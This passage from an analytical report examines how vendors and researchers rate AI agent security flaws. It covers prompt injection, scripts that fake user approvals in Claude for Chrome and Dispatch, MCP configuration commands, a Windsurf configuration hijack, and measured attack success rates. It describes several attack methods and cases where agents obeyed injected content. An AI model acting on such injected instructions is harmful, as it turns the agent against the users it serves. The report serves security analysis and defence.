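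The outside experts in CSO Online's article disagreed. Roy Ben Alta, who runs an AI company, said that agents exist to chain actions together and that companies should control which extensions they deploy. Rock Lambros of the security firm RockCyber replied that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code and then shipped Desktop Extensions without one. His point shows that Anthropic could have limited the damage without first solving prompt injection.

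LayerX made some doubtful claims too. Paz told CSO Online that Microsoft's Copilot and the AI browsers Comet and Atlas ask permission before they go beyond the user's instructions, while Claude doesn't. The article doesn't give the settings for the comparison, and Anthropic's reply implies that Claude didn't ask because the user had told it not to. Eyal Arazi, LayerX's head of product strategy, added that compromising an agentic browser doesn't give access to the computer's files. Seven months later, the security firm Forever Security showed that a hijacked Comet could read any file on the computer, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026).

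### Would a prompt have stopped the attack?

An approval prompt may make less difference than both sides assume. The best evidence is Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to read plans much more critically than individual commands.

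Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

These results have limits. Anthropic published them to justify replacing prompts with the automated check, and the testers had little to lose in a test environment, so people may be more careful with their own computers. Still, if Claude Desktop users behaved like the testers, prompts would have stopped only about one attack in seven. LayerX's event might succeed even more often, because downloading and building code looks routine to a developer.

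Many users also run Claude Code without permission prompts, which makes it hard to call that configuration unreasonable. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the automated check would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The check lets safe actions go ahead without a prompt and blocks risky ones. If the change covers Desktop Extensions, it might stop LayerX's attack, but Anthropic didn't present it as a fix for that finding, and its published test results are for Claude Code. LayerX's finding has no CVE, according to BeyondMachines.

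The new default also weakens the argument Anthropic made in February, because users have not chosen to run their tools without permission prompts if the vendor turned the prompts off.

### What an approving click proves

An approval counts as consent only if it comes from the user. In two other cases in 2026, software clicked on the user's behalf.

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude read and act on web pages. In April, LayerX found that the extension obeyed any script running on the claude.ai website, including scripts that another extension had put there. LayerX named the flaw ClaudeBleed. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's May 6 fix added approval steps for privileged actions, but that LayerX could still take over the agent in some scenarios by switching it to a privileged mode without the user's knowledge.

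Anthropic also limited outside callers to nine preset tasks. Manifold Security then found that another extension could start any of these tasks by faking a click on a button on claude.ai. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome did not check. The Hacker News (2026) examined Claude for Chrome's code, confirmed the flaw and reported that three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar.

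The faked click made a request in the user's place but did not approve it. In the default mode, the user still had to click an approval box before Claude read anything. In a mode called "Act without asking", the task ran silently. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other.

Users learn more from seeing both scores than from seeing one. If a rater has to choose, FIRST's rules support the higher score, provided "Act without asking" is a reasonable configuration, and Anthropic offers it as an ordinary option. The lower score still depends on users noticing that they never asked for the task in the box, and Anthropic's experiment gives little reason to expect they will.

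Forever Security's attack on Claude Dispatch went further by faking the user's approvals. Dispatch lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, but it also accepted instructions from any signed-in session on claude.ai. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) describes a test in which a script on that site sent Claude a request to install a software package. When Claude did not comply immediately, the script sent a reassuring message posing as the user. The approval prompts appeared on the same web page, where the script clicked any "Allow" button once a second. Claude installed the package, which opened the Calculator app to prove that the attacker's code had run.

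In that test, a log of approvals would have shown the user's consent for every request, although nobody had given it. Weizman, in *ThisBash Escape*, argues that a signed-in web session is not in itself evidence that the user authorised a command. The same is true of a click within that session. A vendor that wants to rely on approvals has to collect them somewhere the attacker can't reach, such as a window belonging to the desktop app.

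Both attacks require an extension in the victim's browser that can run scripts on claude.ai, which is a demanding precondition. The extension might be malicious, or it might be a legitimate one that received a compromised update. Such an extension could already read the user's conversations with Claude, so a rater should count only what the flaw adds. The flaw adds access to mail and documents in Claude for Chrome, and the ability to run code on the computer in Dispatch.

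Neither case proves that LayerX was right about Desktop Extensions, where the user really had granted the permission. Anthropic also treated these two reports differently from LayerX's, and did not reply to either that the user was responsible for the permissions. It closed Manifold's report about the faked click because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It accepted the Dispatch report as valid, then closed it as a duplicate of an issue it had found internally.

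But accepting a flaw didn't lead to a quick fix. To stop the faked click, Manifold proposed one line of code that would reject clicks made by scripts. It reported the flaw on May 21, and the affected code was unchanged eight versions later, on July 7, according to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*. The Hacker News found no patch, CVE or advisory as of July 14. Anthropic took the extension out of beta in late August, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). In September, Forever Security disclosed another way for an extension to control the agent and said it had received $600 for the finding.

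Anthropic told Forever Security that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. In early November, the researchers said the attack still worked. According to Dispatch's help page, the feature was closed to new users, but some existing users could "keep using it for now".

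## When is dangerous behaviour a flaw, and when is it the intended design?

Anthropic's reply to LayerX was based on the user's choices. A month earlier, the company had rejected a broader complaint from the security firm OX Security about MCP, the protocol behind those extensions, saying the software was working as designed. OX Security had found that Anthropic's MCP code runs any command named in its configuration, and Anthropic did not change that design. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists twelve CVEs in products that pass commands to this code, but none for the protocol itself.

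### What vendors mean by "by design"

When a vendor calls dangerous behaviour intended, it may mean that the attack crossed no security boundary. A security boundary is a separation between parties or levels of privilege that the vendor promises to enforce. Microsoft said the file-name attack crossed no such boundary, even after Tenable had reproduced it with a newer model and sent a video. On this view, a user who marks a folder as safe in Workspace Trust accepts what its files may do.

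A finder can rebut this kind of answer by identifying someone who crossed a boundary. But vendors decide which boundaries to promise, so a vendor that promised none could never have a vulnerability. The CVE Program's definition guards against this by also counting violations of implicit policies.

Other vendors accept that harm can happen but place the flaw downstream, in the products that developers build with their component. LangChain, which makes a widely used agent framework, told OX that the application's author must validate input from untrusted sources, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. This answer is fair only if the downstream developer could have known about the danger and had a workable way to prevent it.

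A vendor may also reply that it already knows about the problem. Google gave OX this answer about Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, and said it planned no near-term fix. Google also published a list of known issues for Antigravity, a coding tool it released in November 2025. The list included data theft and code execution by prompt injection, so new reports of either were ineligible for rewards.

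A vendor that lists a behaviour as a known issue concedes much more than one that calls it "by design", because it admits that something needs repair. Google pays only the first person to report a bug, so refusing to pay for a known one is consistent and implies nothing about severity. Customers should read such an entry as an unpatched vulnerability. However, Google's list named effects such as data theft, which many different defects can cause. Someone who finds a new defect has little reason to report it if its effect is already on the list.

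### How a line of configuration becomes a command

When an MCP tool runs on the same computer as the assistant, the two normally communicate through STDIO (standard input and output). The developer gives Anthropic's software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code, the name of a program and its arguments. The SDK starts that program with the permissions of the software that called the SDK, and the program and that software exchange text.

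The developer is meant to write a fixed command that starts an MCP server, but the SDK doesn't check what the command does. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that a command that does something else, such as deleting files, still runs, and the SDK reports an error only afterwards, when no server responds.

flyingpenguin, a blog whose author promotes a competing security tool, calls this "execute first, validate second". The order is less damning than it sounds, since a program can't prove that it is an MCP server until it has started. Any useful check would have to examine the command beforehand.

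OX contacted Anthropic on January 7, 2026. According to OX, Anthropic replied that running the command was an explicit part of how STDIO servers work, and that "this design does represent a secure default". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that the only word Anthropic put on the record was "expected". Nine days after OX first contacted it, Anthropic added a note to its security documentation advising caution with STDIO adapters. OX's researchers said the change "didn't fix anything", and published their findings on April 15.

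They had proposed four changes:

- The SDK could start only servers described in a manifest, a file that declares them in advance.
- It could refuse high-risk programs by default.
- Developers could have to set a flag acknowledging the danger before using commands that vary.
- Marketplaces could require a manifest signed by a verified developer.

Anthropic adopted none of them. OX gains from publicity about the problem because it sells a product that now detects the unsafe pattern in customers' code. Anthropic avoids the cost and embarrassment of changing a standard that much of the industry uses.

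### Why the products got CVEs and the protocol didn't

Behaviour is a vulnerability only if an attacker can gain something from it. In the SDK alone, only the developer supplies commands, and the developer can already run commands on that machine. An attack becomes possible when a product lets someone else supply the command, and the products in OX's advisory did this in quite different ways.

| Product | How an attacker supplies the command | Status in OX's advisory |
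|---|---|---|
| LangFlow | Obtains a session token without logging in, then adds an MCP server | No CVE |
| Bisheng | Registers an account, which anyone can do, then adds a server | CVE |
| LiteLLM | Logs in and adds a server | CVE, fixed |
| GPT Researcher | Gets someone who is running it to open a malicious web page | CVE |
| Letta | Logs in and edits a request to select STDIO, which the interface doesn't offer | No CVE, fixed on Letta's own site |

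Letta, a platform for building agents, is the clearest case of dangerous behaviour that wasn't intended. Its interface offered only remote connections, so the company evidently didn't intend customers to start programs on its servers. But the server also accepted STDIO connections, and OX ran commands on the machines that served Letta's paying customers. The case also shows that a finding without a CVE isn't necessarily harmless.

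LiteLLM is harder to judge because its advisory doesn't specify which users can add servers, only that an authenticated user can run commands on the host. The flaw is serious if any employee with an account can add servers, but if only the host's administrators can, it lets them do little that they couldn't already do. OX rates both LiteLLM and LangFlow Critical, although only LiteLLM requires an attacker to log in.

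One of OX's labels could mislead a rater in the opposite direction. The summary table in OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes the attack on DocsGPT, another agent platform, as "MITM transport-type substitution". A man-in-the-middle (MITM) attack normally requires intercepting someone else's traffic, which is difficult. With DocsGPT, as with Letta, attackers only have to edit their own requests.

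Some vendors rejected OX Security's reports because the commands ran in a sandbox. OX agrees that a sandbox can keep an attacker away from other users' data, but notes that the attacker can still mine cryptocurrency or use the vendor's machines as a proxy. These harms fall mostly on the vendor, which is entitled to accept them.

### Why Windsurf was different

OX Security found that several coding tools let injected text change their MCP configuration, but only Windsurf received a CVE (CVE-2026-30615). In OX's demonstration, the victim visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt that looks legitimate. When Windsurf fetches the site, it receives different content containing an injection. The model then adds a malicious server to Windsurf's MCP configuration file, and the server's command runs immediately.

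Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot require at least one user action before the configuration file changes. Their vendors therefore consider the change allowed by the user, even if the user doesn't know what the new configuration will do, as OX complains.

"Zero-click" is a poor description of the Windsurf attack, because in OX's published steps the victim copies a prompt from the attacker's site. "No approval needed" would be more accurate. According to the CVE description, the attack requires only that Windsurf process HTML controlled by an attacker, which might happen without a copied prompt. OX lists both Cursor and Windsurf under zero-click attacks in its summary, but later says Windsurf was the only coding tool that needed no user interaction.

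Windsurf differs from the others, but by less than the contrast between a CVE and no CVE suggests. Suppose a remote attack has low complexity, needs no privileges and gives full control without changing scope. Under CVSS 3.1, it scores 9.8 if it requires no action from the victim and 8.8 if the victim has to approve something. The vendors used this same difference to decide whether a vulnerability existed at all.

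MCP's own rules require more than a click for approval. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), now a final part of the standard, covers one-click installation. The software must show the exact command without truncation, warn that it may be dangerous, and get the user's consent before continuing. The rule doesn't mention an agent that edits its own configuration, but such an edit has the same effect as an installation. A tool that asks only whether it may change a file gives the user much less to judge.

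### Where the 200,000 servers come from

OX searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found 7,374 public servers that it counted as vulnerable. According to VentureBeat, it extrapolated from these to about 200,000 instances in total, or roughly 26 unseen instances for each one it found. OX doesn't explain in its summary how it chose that ratio, and it gives the total as "up to 200,000", which makes the figure an upper limit.

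Other publications repeated the 200,000 figure without consistently making clear that it was an extrapolation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* has "200,000 AI servers at risk" in its headline. bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, refers to more than 200,000 public servers, although OX had counted fewer public servers than that and reached 200,000 by extrapolation. VentureBeat explains the extrapolation near the top of its article but ends by saying that OX "documented" 200,000 servers.

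Even the figure of 7,374 has to be interpreted carefully, because a server with STDIO switched on is exploitable only if an outsider can influence the command. Penligent, another security vendor, says the danger lies in the data flow, the path by which untrusted content reaches the code that launches programs. OX's count of 915 public LangFlow instances is much more informative, because LangFlow had such a path. Anyone who could reach one of those servers could get a session token and add a command. The figure at least counts targets of a particular attack, though some of them may have had protection that the search didn't reveal.

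The other headline number, more than 150 million downloads, is an even worse measure of exposure. flyingpenguin gives 73 million for Anthropic's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers. These add up to 152 million, which is probably where the total came from. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. LiteLLM and FastMCP also both depend on the SDK, so installing either one can count as two downloads.

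### Microsoft and the Copilot reports

In January 2026 the security researcher John Russell described several problems in Microsoft's Copilot. HackingPassion reported that Microsoft had closed the cases, stating that they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". TecnetOne lists direct and indirect prompt injections that exposed the system prompt, a way around file-type limits, and commands run in Copilot's isolated Linux environment. Each of these is best judged by whether it affected anyone other than the user.

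For the direct injection, the answer is probably no. A user who extracts the system prompt learns how Microsoft instructs Copilot but doesn't get anyone else's data, unless Microsoft has put a secret in the prompt. The indirect injection deserves more attention because somebody else's text took control of the user's assistant, but it still exposed only the system prompt. If the same text could have made Copilot send the user's mail to an outsider, the injection would have qualified as Important or Critical under Microsoft's own rules. Neither account says that Russell showed this.

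The file-type bypass was the most disputed. Copilot refuses certain kinds of file, so Russell converted one to base64, which represents any file as plain text, uploaded the text and had Copilot rebuild the file inside the session. TecnetOne asks whether getting around a restriction "meant to protect the system" is a vulnerability. That depends on what the restriction protects. If it stops dangerous files from reaching colleagues or breaking the service, a bypass could hurt other people, and anyone reporting it would need to show one of those effects. According to the published description, Russell uploaded his own file to his own session.

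Isolated environments exist so that an assistant can run code safely, so running commands in one is expected, although it sounds worse. As long as the isolation holds and each user gets a separate environment, the user gains some computing power but nothing that belongs to anyone else. Escaping the environment or finding another customer's files there would be a vulnerability, but neither account describes that.

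Microsoft's decisions therefore look reasonable on the available facts, although its short reply didn't explain its reasoning. A later case shows that a flaw can be serious even when the commands run in a sandbox. PromptArmor found that an attacker could send commands to the sandbox of Copilot Cowork, another Microsoft agent, and receive the results. The attack required a malicious Skill (an add-on for the agent), but the victim only made an ordinary request. The attacker could then take mail from Outlook and files from SharePoint, and pressing the stop button didn't help. PromptArmor reported the problem on June 24, 2026, and Microsoft had mitigated it by August 19. The commands in this case came from an outsider who could steal the user's data, whereas in Russell's case they came from the user.

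### A component can't police every use

The best argument for Anthropic is that the SDK can't distinguish a command written by a developer from one a stranger typed into a web form, because it receives both as plain text. Only the product can identify its users and check what they are allowed to do. Programming languages have long included functions that start other programs, and people don't consider those functions vulnerabilities just because some websites pass visitors' input to them.

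In VentureBeat's version of this argument, the trust boundary lies with whoever controls the configuration file, so anyone who can write to the file is by definition allowed to run commands on the machine. Limiting what STDIO may launch would either break a feature meant to launch programs or move the attack into the program it launches.

OX's evidence supports the last point better than OX admits. Flowise and Upsonic, two tools for building agents, allowed only a few commands as a safeguard. OX got past both safeguards in a single step, because one of the allowed programs has an option that runs any other command. OX and flyingpenguin take this as proof that developers can't be expected to solve the problem. But the default list that OX wanted Anthropic to adopt might well have failed in the same way. According to CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026), it would have blocked shells and programs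 such as curl and rm. OX got past Flowise's filter with a program that developers commonly use to start MCP servers, so the SDK could hardly block it.

The marketplace finding is also weak evidence against the SDK. OX submitted a harmless test server to 11 MCP registries and nine accepted it, which is a poor result for the registries. But a user who installs a malicious server runs the attacker's program no matter how the SDK starts it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* makes this point and states that the STDIO transport "is not a sandbox".

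### An unsafe default repeats the same flaw

The argument for OX's position starts from the number of developers who made the same mistake. Besides its own findings, OX Security lists five CVEs that other researchers reported separately in 2025 and 2026, all caused by untrusted input reaching STDIO commands. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the firm Reputation, told VentureBeat that a failure repeated across so many independent products is no longer a developer's mistake. "Guidance is not an architectural control," Rees said, but also credited Anthropic for updating its guidance.

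The remedy for SQL injection supports OX's position on this point. Parameterised queries made the safe method easy for developers without removing the dangerous one. An MCP SDK could similarly let developers register the servers they intend to run, so that users choose one by name from a list instead of supplying a command. The SDK wouldn't need to detect malicious commands. This would also answer the objection about breaking the transport, because developers who needed arbitrary commands could still opt in to using them.

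An SDK that refused unregistered commands would help some products more than others. It might well have helped Letta and DocsGPT, where STDIO seems to have remained available on the server without anyone intending to offer it, because somebody would have had to notice. LangFlow deliberately lets users add their own servers, so its developers would presumably have switched the restriction off. Its main problem was that strangers could get in without logging in, which a change to MCP wouldn't fix.

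### Tests for telling the cases apart

The first question should be whether an outsider gained anything from someone else, because the answer settles many disputes without any argument about intentions. Letta, Windsurf and Copilot Cowork pass this test, but Russell's file-type bypass fails it on the published facts. The SDK can't pass it alone, which is a good reason for the protocol not to have a CVE. That doesn't make the design good, because a component with no vulnerability of its own can still have a default that its makers should change.

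For the cases that remain, it helps to ask whether documentation warned the people at risk before they made their choice. Anthropic's caution of January 2026 came after OX's report and is addressed to developers, so someone using a chatbot built on the SDK would never see it. Delimarsky's rule supports the MCP project's case better, since it dates from July 2025 and puts the warning in front of the person about to run the command. It also shows that MCP's maintainers knew early on how dangerous these configurations could be. A warning works less well as a substitute for a repair. Upsonic responded to OX by adding a warning, but its allowlist remained just as easy to bypass.

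A safer default also has to be feasible. Windsurf has the weakest defence here, because its competitors already asked for confirmation before changing the same kind of file. Letta could refuse STDIO without removing anything its interface offered. If the SDK refused every unregistered command, existing software would break, and the extent of the disruption would depend on how many products rely on the current behaviour. Adding a safe method alongside the old one would cause much less disruption but protect fewer people.

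The last question is who can fix the problem with the least work. Changing ten SDKs is certainly easier than correcting more than 200 projects one at a time. OX argues that one upstream change would protect everyone instantly, but each project would still have to adopt the new version. Some downstream fixes were also easy, and some, such as requiring a login, could only be made by the product's developer. The sensible division is for product developers to close the routes that let outsiders reach the command, and for the SDK's maintainers to make those routes harder to open by accident.

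Anthropic is no longer solely responsible for the upstream part, because it donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, shortly before OX's report. The scope of the MCP project's Security Interest Group now includes isolating STDIO processes and ways for software to verify the programs it starts.

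## How should an attack that works only some of the time be rated?

A command in an MCP server's configuration runs every time the software starts that server. A prompt injection works only when the model follows it, so its severity depends partly on how often that happens. The people who discover injections seldom report this rate, and those who discovered EchoLeak and the calendar attack did not.

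### Why the same text works once and fails the next time

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the product's software normally picks among the likely ones at random. One different token early on can decide whether the model calls a tool or just writes a summary. Agents vary even more, because each step depends on what the previous tool returned. In a real mailbox, the messages around an attacker's email also vary.

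A finder who tries twenty wordings and publishes the one that worked has selected partly for luck. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reran injections that had succeeded in a public competition, and many failed against the same model. A single failure is equally weak evidence, since *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that a model which refuses a harmful request once may comply when someone repeats it unchanged.

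A model update can greatly change an attack's success rate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report it published with the model in July 2026, describes an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against the older Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. Filters that inspect tool results before the model acts on them cut those rates to 2.09% and 0.18%.

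An attack's success rate can also rise when the model itself hasn't changed. In September Anthropic reported a rate of 2.68% for Opus 5 on what appears to be the same coding test. A likely reason is that the newer test included classifiers that hand some requests to an earlier model, as Anthropic's products do. If so, the classifiers made the product easier to hijack while guarding against a different danger.

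### What a report should state

The first thing to check is how many trials the attack's success rate is based on. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tested one injection style 24 times on a small open model, which followed the injected instructions 12 times. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%. With 50 trials, the margin would still be about 14 points either way.

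*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) used a test design that finders could copy. It ran each injection 50 times, in a fresh environment each time so that nothing carried over between runs. It counted a run as a success only if the agent finished the whole malicious task, such as pushing code with a backdoor to a repository. It also recorded whether the agent warned the user.

The definition of success can affect an attack's measured success rate more than sampling error does. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) judged the same 14,560 runs of one agent by two methods. The methods gave similar rates of complete success, 5.6% and 5.3%, but different rates of partial success, 2.0% and 7.3%. A finder who counts complete and partial successes together as runs where the attack "influenced" the agent could honestly claim 7.6% or 12.6%, depending on the method.

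A report also needs the model version (or the test date, if the vendor doesn't disclose the version), the settings, and the filters that were on. Even specialists can mislabel the settings. Gray Swan, which runs several of Anthropic's injection tests, discovered that runs it had labelled "without thinking" had used the model's extended reasoning because a default had changed.

The last item is whether the attacker adapted to the defences. Stopping a hundred old injections is an easy test for a filter, because nobody rewrote them after they failed. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tried to separate the effect of retrying an attack from the effect of adapting it. Retrying raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single attempt, and rewriting the attack in response to failures added another 8.3. The 8.3-point estimate comes from only 96 cases, with an interval from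 −4 to +21, so adaptation may have added nothing in that test.

Vendors should give readers the same details. In early 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published attack success rates for 1 to 200 attempts, while OpenAI and Google did not.

### The same model in three studies

Dziemian and colleagues analysed the largest of these comparisons across models, a competition that Gray Swan ran with sponsorship from AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. Several of those companies' employees are co-authors of the paper. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, in 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and control of a computer's screen. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and show no sign of it in its final reply.

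About 3% of attempts succeeded, or 8,648 in total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger. But the figures may be too low for rating severity, because they include participants' early, unrefined attempts, while a criminal would send the version that worked. A selected set of 44 attacks that had worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models.

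Newer models resist attacks better on a benchmark built from such competitions. According to Anthropic, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds 1.0% of the time against its Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the strongest rival and between 24% and 53% against most others. Gray Swan did the testing, but Anthropic chose to publish the comparison.

Rates from different studies are hardly comparable. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.3% of attempts succeeded in the competition and 8.4% of attacks succeeded in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October. In *AgentRedBench* the figure was 79.5%. That study allowed up to five attempts per scenario, counted partial successes and used scenarios pre-selected with Haiku, so Dingeto and Leeney regard their rates as upper bounds. A finder could cite 79.5% and a vendor 1.3%, both from real research about the same model.

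### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI's safety bounty accepts a hijacked agent only if the behaviour is "reproducible at least 50% of the time". This is a poor measure of danger, because attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

| Success rate per attempt | 1 target | 10 targets | 100 targets | 1,000 targets |
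|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

An attack that works 40% of the time fails OpenAI's test but will almost certainly succeed against at least one of ten targets. One that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding against at least one of a hundred.

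These percentages can mislead in the other direction, since they don't reflect the number of victims. Anthropic writes that an email sent to a thousand inboxes "compromises every agent that summarizes it", which is true only if the attack never fails. If an agent summarizes the email in every inbox, an attack that works 1% of the time would compromise about ten agents, and one that works 50% of the time would compromise about five hundred.

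How much a low success rate should reduce severity therefore depends on what the attacker wants. A low rate makes little difference to a thief who can email a whole company and needs only one employee's password, but it matters much more if the target is one particular executive, who might notice a failed attempt. In CVSS 3.1, the only place to record any of this is the attack complexity metric, which can be either low or high.

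Research papers also summarise repeated attempts in opposite ways. One measure in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* counts a test case as a success if any of N attempts works. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) estimates the chance that all k trials succeed. If five independent attempts each have a 40% chance of success, the first method gives 92% and the second gives 1%.

### When attempts are not independent

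The formula is inaccurate when attempts share a cause of success or failure. Suppose half of users have switched on web access, and an injection works 80% of the time on them and never on the rest, for an average of 40%. Ten emails to ten randomly chosen users have a 99.4% chance of at least one success. Ten emails to one randomly chosen user have only about a 50% chance, because half of all users are immune.

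In Anthropic's tests, successful attacks clustered in certain scenarios. If every attempt against Opus 4.8 had an independent 7.03% chance of success, 200 attempts at each of the 40 coding scenarios would have broken practically all of them, but no attempt succeeded in 17. When successes cluster, the overall rate can also hide a weak spot. In Anthropic's July tests of screen control, 0.54% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all of them in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, which is the relevant rate for a customer whose work resembles it.

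Rewording the prompt also helps an attacker. From the rates they had measured on the small model, Aljumaily and colleagues calculated that an attacker had a 99.6% chance of succeeding within ten attempts by varying the wording, compared with 93.6% by resending the same prompt.

In a hosted product, many targets also share the vendor's defences. If a filter detects the email, it can block every copy, and if the vendor notices the first victim, it can protect the rest. An attacker therefore has a better chance of success by sending a thousand emails in one minute than by sending them over a month.

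### What the rule is good for

The 50% rule makes it manageable for someone at OpenAI to confirm each report and later check the repair. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five fresh runs, so five failures after the repair are decent evidence that something changed. For an attack that works 1% of the time, the tester would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed once, then about as many failed runs to trust the repair, which is too many to do by hand for dozens of reports.

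OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of trials, so the outcome of a borderline case depends largely on chance. In ten runs, an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% has a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times, and one with a true rate of 40% has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times.

So, as with other bounty exclusions, a rejection under the rule is very weak evidence of how severe an attack is. OpenAI could also accept less reliable attacks from finders who count the successes and failures themselves. A log of 20 successes in 200 fresh runs is better evidence than three successes out of five, even though the attack works only 10% of the time.

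### What counts as a fix?

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent-security firm Zenity, argued in April 2025 that a vendor protects almost nobody by blocking the wording of a working injection, because another prompt will surface, often the same day. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, Bargury objects to treating each successful prompt as a vulnerability to be reported privately, and argues that calling one fixed gives users a false sense of security. Bargury would have researchers share prompts publicly as soon as they can, as they do with malware, and reserve vulnerability reports for flaws in an agent's architecture.

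Bargury is right about individual prompts, but the comparison with malware is weaker. A published malware fingerprint helps anyone who runs antivirus software, whereas customers of a hosted assistant often can't add their own filter, so publishing a working prompt may help attackers before it helps defenders.

Counting prompts also exaggerates how many weaknesses there are. The competition's organisers removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one word changed counted as new. One template, which told the model it was in a simulation, accounted for 63 nearly identical entries and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

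*PIPETTE* (2026), a study of automated attack tools, shows that training a model on a larger collection of working attacks can lead to a weaker repair. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports that one tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection and then attacked it with methods it had not encountered. At worst, attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on the larger collection and in 11 against the other version. The test was small and used deliberately hard cases, but three of the four set-ups gave the same pattern. The researchers attribute it to the tools mostly rewording a few tricks.

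Better training reduces attack success rates. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company uses to find and fix weaknesses before a model's wider release. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) writes that developers can't prevent injection in general but are getting much better at blocking specific cases. But a lower success rate is only a partial fix. If a vendor cuts an attack's success rate from 40% to 4%, it prevents nine out of ten thefts, but an attacker with a hundred targets still has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

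The alternative is to close the route to the harm. Aljumaily and colleagues put a program between the model and its tools that allowed only the actions the user's task required. With a somewhat larger open model, the injection got the model to request the attacker's action in 84% of attacks, but the program let only 7.7% through. The agent completed as many legitimate tasks as it did without the program. With a slightly looser set of checks, an attacker succeeded on about 23% of tasks whether they had one attempt or ten.

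A vendor can test this kind of repair without knowing any clever prompts, by assuming that the model will do whatever the attacker wants and checking whether data can still leave. The attack's success rate then doesn't matter. But the vendor must find every route. Aim Labs had three ways of getting data out of Copilot, and closing the one through Teams would have left the clickable link and SharePoint open.

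Some attacks misuse an action that the product is supposed to take, so a vendor can't stop them by blocking that action. For example, every injection that got past the stricter program falsified a report that the agent was supposed to write anyway. A vendor can only make such attacks succeed less often, and when it claims a fix, it should give the new success rate, measured against an attacker who knows about the change.

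## Do raters agree, and would scoring built for AI do better?

People who score ordinary software flaws with CVSS disagree even when they have nothing at stake, so the gap between Microsoft's 9.3 and NVD's 7.5 for EchoLeak may not need a special explanation, such as a conflict of interest or the novelty of AI. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work. In the winter of 2020–21, each participant used version 3.1 to score four real flaws from written descriptions. None of the flaws involved a language model.

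### People disagree with each other and with themselves

In one of the flaws, an attacker had planted malicious code in a web page, and the code ran in the browser of anyone who visited. Only 58% of participants said that this required user interaction, and their agreement was 0.02 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). When the victim had to click a link the attacker had made, 76% said that interaction was required.

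In its published examples, FIRST rates user interaction as Required for both cases, because even in the first the victim has to navigate to the page. The dispute over whether asking Copilot a question counts as interaction is very similar, and FIRST's reasoning supports counting it, at least under version 3.1.

Scope ratings were worse. About 60% of participants chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed regardless of the type of flaw, although the right answer differed from flaw to flaw. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Scope also accounts for most of the difference between Microsoft's and NVD's scores for EchoLeak.

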